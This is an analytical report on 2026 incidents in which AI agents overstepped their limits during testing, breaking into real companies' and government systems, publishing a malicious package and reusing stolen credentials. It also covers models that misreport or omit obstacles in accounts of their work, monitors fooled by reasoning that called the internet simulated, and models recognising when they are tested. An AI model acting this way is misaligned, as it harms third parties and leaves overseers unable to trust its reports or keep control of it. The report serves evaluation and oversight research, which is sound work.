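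The earliest break-in, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model couldn't reach its target and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, according to SecurityWeek. It had no way to do so and went on to break into outside systems.

Opus 4.7 also had trouble reaching its target, an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs the model found the real company online and attacked it, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop.

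Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository so that an invented company would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them.

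The remaining case involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). After its target machine shut down automatically at 24 hours, the model searched for another target, broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it recognized the company's name.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records for similar cases. It started on July 23 and had identified three break-ins by July 24. It notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

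The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of records from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while assembling material for METR, and the January break-in was among them. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more closely and found no other case of similar severity.

### What the system cards had covered

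Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so it already had the record of the January break-in when it published that model's system card. The order is less certain for the other three models. In July Anthropic gave a date for only the earliest of their cases, which it placed in April. That was probably the attack by Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It regularly runs these exercises before a release, so both break-ins probably happened before the models' cards came out. The internal model was not meant for release, so no card would have covered it. A date in its reasoning suggests that it ran in June.

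According to Anthropic, earlier cards had described milder forms of the same behavior. Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had searched for users' credentials by inspecting running programs. A careful reader could have learned from these passages that Claude sometimes oversteps its limits to finish a task, but not that it had already done this to a real company, because nobody at Anthropic knew.

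This was therefore a failure of testing, not reporting. It was unusual because the tests had produced the evidence but nobody had read it. If Anthropic had found the January record in time, it could have disclosed the break-in in the Opus 4.6 card. It could also have checked Irregular's other exercises for open connections, which would probably have prevented the three later break-ins.

Anthropic also ran separate tests for misaligned behavior before its releases, and it acknowledges that these gave no warning of anything so severe. It had never tried a security exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted area.

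### Why nobody noticed at the time

The testers believed that everything the models could reach was fictional, so the runs seemed to carry little risk whatever the models did. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Checking every route to the internet before the tests could have exposed the mistake.

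Someone who sees only the score on such an exercise also learns little about what happened. A model that gives up after an hour scores zero, and so does one that spends 30 hours breaking into a stranger's database and never finds the flag. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the full record of actions, which for Mythos 5 runs to almost 1,900 steps.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but it generally used automated reviews of only a sample of the records afterward. It did not disclose the size of the sample. If the sample were a random 5%, the chance that it included at least one of the six runs involved in the three break-ins disclosed in July would be about 26% (1 − 0.95^6). Even then, the automated review would have had to identify the target as real.

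Monitoring might not have caught the Mythos 5 break-in. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the other two break-ins disclosed in July.

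Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and end a run if the model leaves its permitted area. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to access the internet instead of stating that it has no access. This change is useful because a model that finds a connection after being told there is none has reason to conclude that the connection is fake. An instruction to stay offline still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake.

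### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Claude had been told in the prompts that it had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

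Anthropic based the new explanation partly on experiments with the test records. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results the model had received during its break-in, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the break-in, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

In another experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It dropped its original plan in every replay only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish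 the package in 22% of replays.

The experiments also weaken the most reassuring part of the July account, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the point where that model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). But if the model tends to stick to an earlier decision, which Anthropic considers possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

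The intrusions were partly due to the design of the exercises, which gave the models no way to quit an impossible task. When Anthropic added a command that let the internal model end a broken exercise without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't be the whole explanation. Across the institute's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic agents, 10 of 122 runs included real actions that the researchers had not authorized, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. In one of the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

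Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where customers are not asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. This is a good argument for Fable 5 but a weaker one for Mythos 5, which lacks those classifiers and behaved worst in Anthropic's later tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed exercise, since the test was designed to provoke such behavior. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for partners who use Mythos 5.

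### OpenAI's agents and the delays before discovery

On June 18, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending logged into an Australian Medicare statistics service. After running into obstacles, it gained access to three more government systems, UA.News reports. The Medicare service holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that store individual claims. Australian authorities criticized OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) calls the agent an experimental model, so its behavior doesn't necessarily contradict the system card of any model OpenAI had released.

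Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including a German coding forum and a website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had taken images supplied by ChatGPT users and posted them to photo-sharing sites. Those users had not been using the agents themselves.

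The time that developers needed to discover an intrusion ranged from minutes to months. All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer's role became public | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | About 7 months |
| Opus 4.7 | Probably April | July 24 | July 30 | About 3 months |
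| Mythos 5 | Probably between April and June 9 | July 24 | July 30 | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal model | Apparently June | July 24 | July 30 | 3 to 8 weeks |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare | June 18 | By mid-September | September | Up to 3 months |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | About a week |
| OpenAI agent in a training run | September 20 | September 20 | September 25 | 15 minutes |

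Most of the delay in the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July came before the company discovered them. It published its account within a week of finding them. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents fairly quickly, after Hugging Face had noticed and announced it.

OpenAI discovered the September intrusion fastest because it was monitoring the run. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent that was supposed to work offline had reached a public chatbot, and that the monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended training and other work with its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

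The longest delays may be missing from the table, because it covers only intrusions that somebody found.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a problem caught before release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

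The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and this improvement may help explain the problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a shop's price list, but the file is locked. A lazy agent gives up at once, while an overeager one finds the manager's password in another folder, changes the file and reports only that the prices are up to date. Training an agent to push through obstacles may also make it more likely to take the password. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance remains difficult to find.

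The decision is good evidence that tests before release can detect unauthorized action and that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of it. OpenAI was unusually alert to this fault after its agents' intrusions over the summer, so it might have treated the same results more leniently a year earlier. News reports on the decision included no failure rates or passing mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether competitors have released models that would have failed the same tests.

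OpenAI's later releases don't make its standard much clearer. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it said was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and disclose obstacles honestly, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in their system card that both models more often omit obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier.

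The fault may be milder in the new models. OpenAI may also have decided it was acceptable to release them while it investigated the cause. Customers at least have a warning in the card, so they know to check an agent's account of its work. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its good results on other behavior somewhat less convincing.

### What outsiders can check

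Outsiders have more evidence about the Mythos 5 break-in than about GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic published the record of the run. It has not published records of the other three, explaining in July that it wanted to protect the affected organizations. Irregular told Axios that month that it was conducting its own investigation.

METR agreed to investigate all four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of records and to Anthropic's employees. METR (2026) also stated on August 31 that an initial scan of its own tests for similar accidents had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

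These terms are much better than those of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A review of this kind can test the company's reasoning, but it can't reveal an incident that the company overlooked or left out.

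On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* criticizes such arrangements because they are voluntary and leave companies considerable control over what outsiders see. It also notes that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already had a business partnership with the company.

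METR's access should make it harder for Anthropic to keep a known incident out of its reports. But it might not have exposed the January break-in any sooner, since Anthropic had the record for about seven months before anyone there found it.

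## How well testing can predict behavior after release

Some failures are too rare to occur during testing, so unlike the January break-in, they leave no record in a developer's files. Simple statistics show how rare a failure must be for a test of a given size to miss it. OpenAI has also tried to forecast, before release, how often its models will misbehave.

### What a clean test result rules out

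A developer's chance of seeing a failure in testing follows the same formula as a Claude user's chance of meeting a server fault. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, *n* independent tests reveal at least one failure with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula also gives the rule of thumb that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result is about 3/*n*. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

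A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If customers then use the model ten million times, anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures would be consistent with the test result.

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations and the developer tests one million, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance.

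Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, but developers often write many prompts from a few templates. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 rewordings of each of 20 situations, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the developer has in effect run only 20 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%.

The calculations are also valid only if the prompts are representative of what users will send. Developers often choose difficult prompts, which makes failures look more common than they are. They also tend to write prompts about dangers they already know, so a test with no failures provides no evidence about subjects they left out. Finally, a person or an automated grader has to recognize each failure. If an automated grader detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

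### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always used the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

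Some of this increase may come from errors by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 20,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers about 39% of the time. But the basic finding is plausible, and it means sampling one answer per prompt is a weak test of a model that will receive the same request from thousands of people.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce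 it. The estimate is therefore 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the researchers would most likely have seen no failures.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another.

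Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with the next problem, which is how to get from a few hundred tested requests to the far larger number that users will send. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each test request, the probability that the model's answer will be harmful.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates these probabilities, on a suitable scale, to how rare such risky requests are.
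4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The line depends on the highest probability rising in a regular way as the number of requests grows. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of that probability by a quarter.

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
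| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−3.4, or about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−2.5, or about 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A developer that tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but the forecast is that a user will eventually find a request that produces one about once in 340 attempts.

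To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from one in a billion, but a tenfold underestimate could matter a great deal for a chemical weapon. Across all the settings they tested, their method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

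The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest test requests, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. The researchers drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when real users' requests differ from the testers', which is often the larger problem.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation reduces the mismatch between test prompts and real use by taking the prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

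1. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages to its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and removes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. OpenAI fixes a list of behaviors and a grading method for each one, then counts how often each occurs. These rates are its forecasts.
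5. After the release, it applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

Step 5 is the main advance over an ordinary evaluation, because a score on a fixed set of prompts usually includes no prediction that later events could prove wrong.

In its June 2026 study, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviors, 11 involving forbidden or harmful content and nine involving dishonesty or other forms of misalignment. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out business customers, the API, its coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

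OpenAI registered its predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4 and made the others retrospectively. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the release, but replaced it on April 20, when users already had the model, with a set from an improved version of the simulation. The headline results for GPT-5.4 come from the second set. According to the paper, nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, so they could not have adjusted the new predictions to fit.

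### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times for its forecasts. If the true rate of a behavior is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common than OpenAI had predicted.

The following selection shows how much the quality of the forecasts varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

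| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecast correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which would have been very useful to someone deciding whether to release the model. For fabricated facts, OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth, so that forecast would have been falsely reassuring.

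OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was its Challenging Prompts test, which it uses in system cards and builds from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other was to assume that each behavior would be as common as it was in the previous model.

| Question | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Did it predict the direction of large changes? | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
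| Did it predict the direction of all changes? | 20 of 27 (74%) | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| For GPT-5.4, was it more accurate than Challenging Prompts? | In 6 of 9 categories | In 3 of 9 |
| For GPT-5.4, was it more accurate than the previous model's rate? | In 11 of 20 categories | In 9 of 20 |

The first two rows combine three model releases. Large changes are those by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasizes them because they matter most for safety. But a developer learns which behaviors changed that much only after release, so the second row is a better guide to how much it could have trusted the predictions beforehand.

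The gap in the first row also depends partly on extremist content. The Challenging Prompts test found no extremist answers from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which OpenAI counted as wrong all three times. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

OpenAI's registered statistical tests did not support its main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. The comparison with Challenging Prompts narrowly favored the simulation (*p* = 0.047). However, OpenAI had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation, even though the correction made their own method look worse.

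To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained. This suggests that the errors came from how OpenAI generated the replies, not from the choice of conversations. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the test software and ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. They estimate that in a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

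They also found that the rate of a behavior often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A rate published on release day could therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the developer never changes the model.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. Unfamiliar behaviors had to be more common to be discovered. OpenAI assumed that its auditor would notice any that appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 conversations it could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000.

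### Whether models can recognize a test

A forecast from any test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. To see whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference, OpenAI showed it records of its own conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations. For the traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

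The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabeled seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted. OpenAI therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that the model had raised the possibility of being tested on its own.

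| Source of the conversations | States that its alignment is being tested | Reasons about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Most of the 26.8% comes from one test, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 43.7% of that test's runs, but in 4% or fewer of the runs in almost every other scheming test. The difference between real use and traditional tests is still very large for reasoning about oversight.

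OpenAI made this comparison under favorable conditions, because it replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations through GPT-5.2. Before a real release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they differ from its own.

Other developers' models can recognize tests too. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish evaluations from real use when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows with model size across several families of open models.

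### Whether awareness changes behavior

Recognizing a test matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves. The most direct way to check this is to change how strongly the model suspects a test and see whether its behavior changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that awareness had improved its test results. But the same signals may also help the model recognize suspicious requests from real users, in which case suppressing them would make it less careful whether or not it suspected a test.

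Models' awareness that they are being tested also makes it harder to judge whether safety training has worked. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The company cautioned that these drops might be partly due to the models becoming better at recognizing tests.

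Simple comparisons can exaggerate the effect of test awareness on refusals. Suppose a crude test prompt and a realistic one each produce 100 answers. The model mentions a test in 50 answers to the crude prompt and 10 answers to the realistic one. It refuses the crude request 90% of the time and the realistic one 30% of the time, whether or not it mentions a test. If researchers pool the answers, they will find refusals in 48 of the 60 that mention a test (80%) and 72 of the 140 that don't (51%). Awareness seems to raise the refusal rate by 29 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example.

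In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) avoided this mistake by comparing answers to the same prompt. They studied an open model whose developer had published versions from many points in its training. The effect of evaluation awareness on refusals varied widely between versions, though it seemed to increase during the final stage of reinforcement learning.

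They also traced some of the awareness to the model's training on example answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Of the safety-related examples they checked, 21% mentioned the possibility of a test. Many such remarks may therefore be imitation, and need not mean that the model is planning to deceive its testers.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. Using the most informative layer of each model, a simple detector given one test prompt and one real prompt could pick out the test more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The strength of the internal signal on a particular prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The study did not measure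 whether this signal made the models behave better or worse.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, showed that a model's behavior can depend on an awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. The researchers trained models to add a harmless kind of label to code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added the labels more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that the effect is common in commercial models.

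Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences. The model's belief about the purpose of the test also matters. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

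These results show that test scores are hard to correct for a model's awareness of being tested, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the prompt. Making the test realistic is safer. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that a plausible task matters more than a realistic setting. An office scenario with convincing names and emails may still look like a test if nobody would ask an assistant to do the job.

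### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. The recording contains only the results of commands the older model ran, such as a list of files. The new model may run a different command, which has no recorded result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI has another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the results of the new agent's actions. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gives GPT-5.4 the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. OpenAI tested this method on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex.

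A separate copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, it was wrong in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were the same model and may miss the same flaws. A realistic-looking record can also be wrong in an important detail, for example if a simulated server accepts a password that the real one would have rejected.

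In a second encouraging check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through the same model with simulated tools and found roughly the same rates of misaligned behavior as in real use. It then used the method on GPT-5.5 before release and predicted that the new model would be more misaligned in most categories. The study does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

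Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered it by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models to see how well WildChat could replace its private data.

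Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and without it the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

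An auditor could use these results to find a large problem or roughly compare two chatbots, but not to verify a rate in a system card. In a companion post, OpenAI says that WildChat works worst for technical and agentic misbehavior, where people's use of AI has changed most since 2023. OpenAI checked the method only against ChatGPT. WildChat may be a worse guide to other companies' products, because its conversations came from users of OpenAI's models.

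### What replayed conversations leave out

People change what they ask when a model improves. A user who gave an older model short paragraphs to edit may give its successor a whole contract to negotiate, and no old conversation will contain that request. New tools and events in the news also change what people ask. OpenAI can reduce the problem by replaying its most recent conversations, but these won't include requests that nobody has made yet. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) acknowledges that some failures will appear only after release and proposes looking for them in users' responses, since people often object when a model has done something wrong.

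The simulation also produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't reproduce a chat in which the new model's own replies gradually weaken its safeguards, as happened with ChatGPT. In early experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they were measuring overall rates, which a few very long conversations would hardly affect.

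Several of the forecasts depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's grader detects fabricated facts from doubts the model writes there. If a future model stopped writing down such doubts, the measured rate of fabrication would fall even if the model invented just as many facts, and a developer might mistakenly report an improvement.

Deliberate attacks are the hardest to predict from past use. Most users aren't trying to break the safeguards, and the attacks in old conversations were aimed at an older model. Attackers study a new model after its release and change their methods until something works. They also share their successes, so one failure makes others more likely. If someone discovers a jailbreak and posts it online, a failure that had a one-in-ten-million chance may happen thousands of times within days. OpenAI therefore recommends deployment simulation as a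 supplement to red teaming and targeted tests of severe risks.

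## Whether reports are corrected after a problem appears

Some faults will always escape testing, so readers also depend on what a developer does with a report once a fault becomes known. The developer can amend the report, explain the problem in a separate post, or test for it in the next model's report. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have mostly published separate posts and tested for the problem in later reports, leaving the original report unchanged.

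### What happened to five reports

| Original report | Changes to the report | Separate explanation | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 8, 2024 | No note about sycophancy as of August 2026 | Posts of April 29 and May 2, 2025 | Sycophancy test in the GPT-5 card, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | No mention of false searches or goblins | Posts of December 2025 and April 29, 2026 | GPT-5.1's deception rate in the GPT-5.2 card, December 2025 |
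| Grok 4, August 20, 2025 | No mention of the July posts | Thread on X, July 12, 2025 | Grok 4.1 card, November 2025, with largely similar tests |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | None announced with the disclosure of the break-ins | Posts of July 30, August 31 and September 9, 2026 | Section on out-of-scope cyberattacks in the Mythos 5.1 card, September 1, 2026 |
| Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Revised June 11 and 25, but not for the bypass | Post of June 30, 2026 | New tests of vulnerability finding in the Fable 5.1 card, September 1, 2026 |

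Grok 4 is unusual because xAI had no report to correct in July 2025. xAI could have described the July posts in the Grok 4 card it published in August, but it did not. It marked the card "Last updated: August 20, 2025" but included no list of changes, so readers can't tell whether an earlier version existed.

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the front of many of its cards, which makes omissions easier to see. It revised the Fable 5 card on June 25, while the model was suspended because of the bypass. It fixed a link, corrected its description of how it ran one benchmark, and changed a risk rating that didn't match the rest of the card. It added nothing about the bypass or the suspension.

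### Which errors developers do correct

Most entries in Anthropic's changelogs correct statements that were wrong when published. Some are trivial. Anthropic lowered one score in the Opus 4.6 card from 70.7% to 70.6%, and its only listed correction to the Opus 4.8 card changed the description of a token limit.

Other corrections matter more. The Opus 4.5 card originally said that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that it had also used the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on, but the correction still helps readers judge how much practice the model had. Anthropic also removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card a day after publication because a different model had written it.

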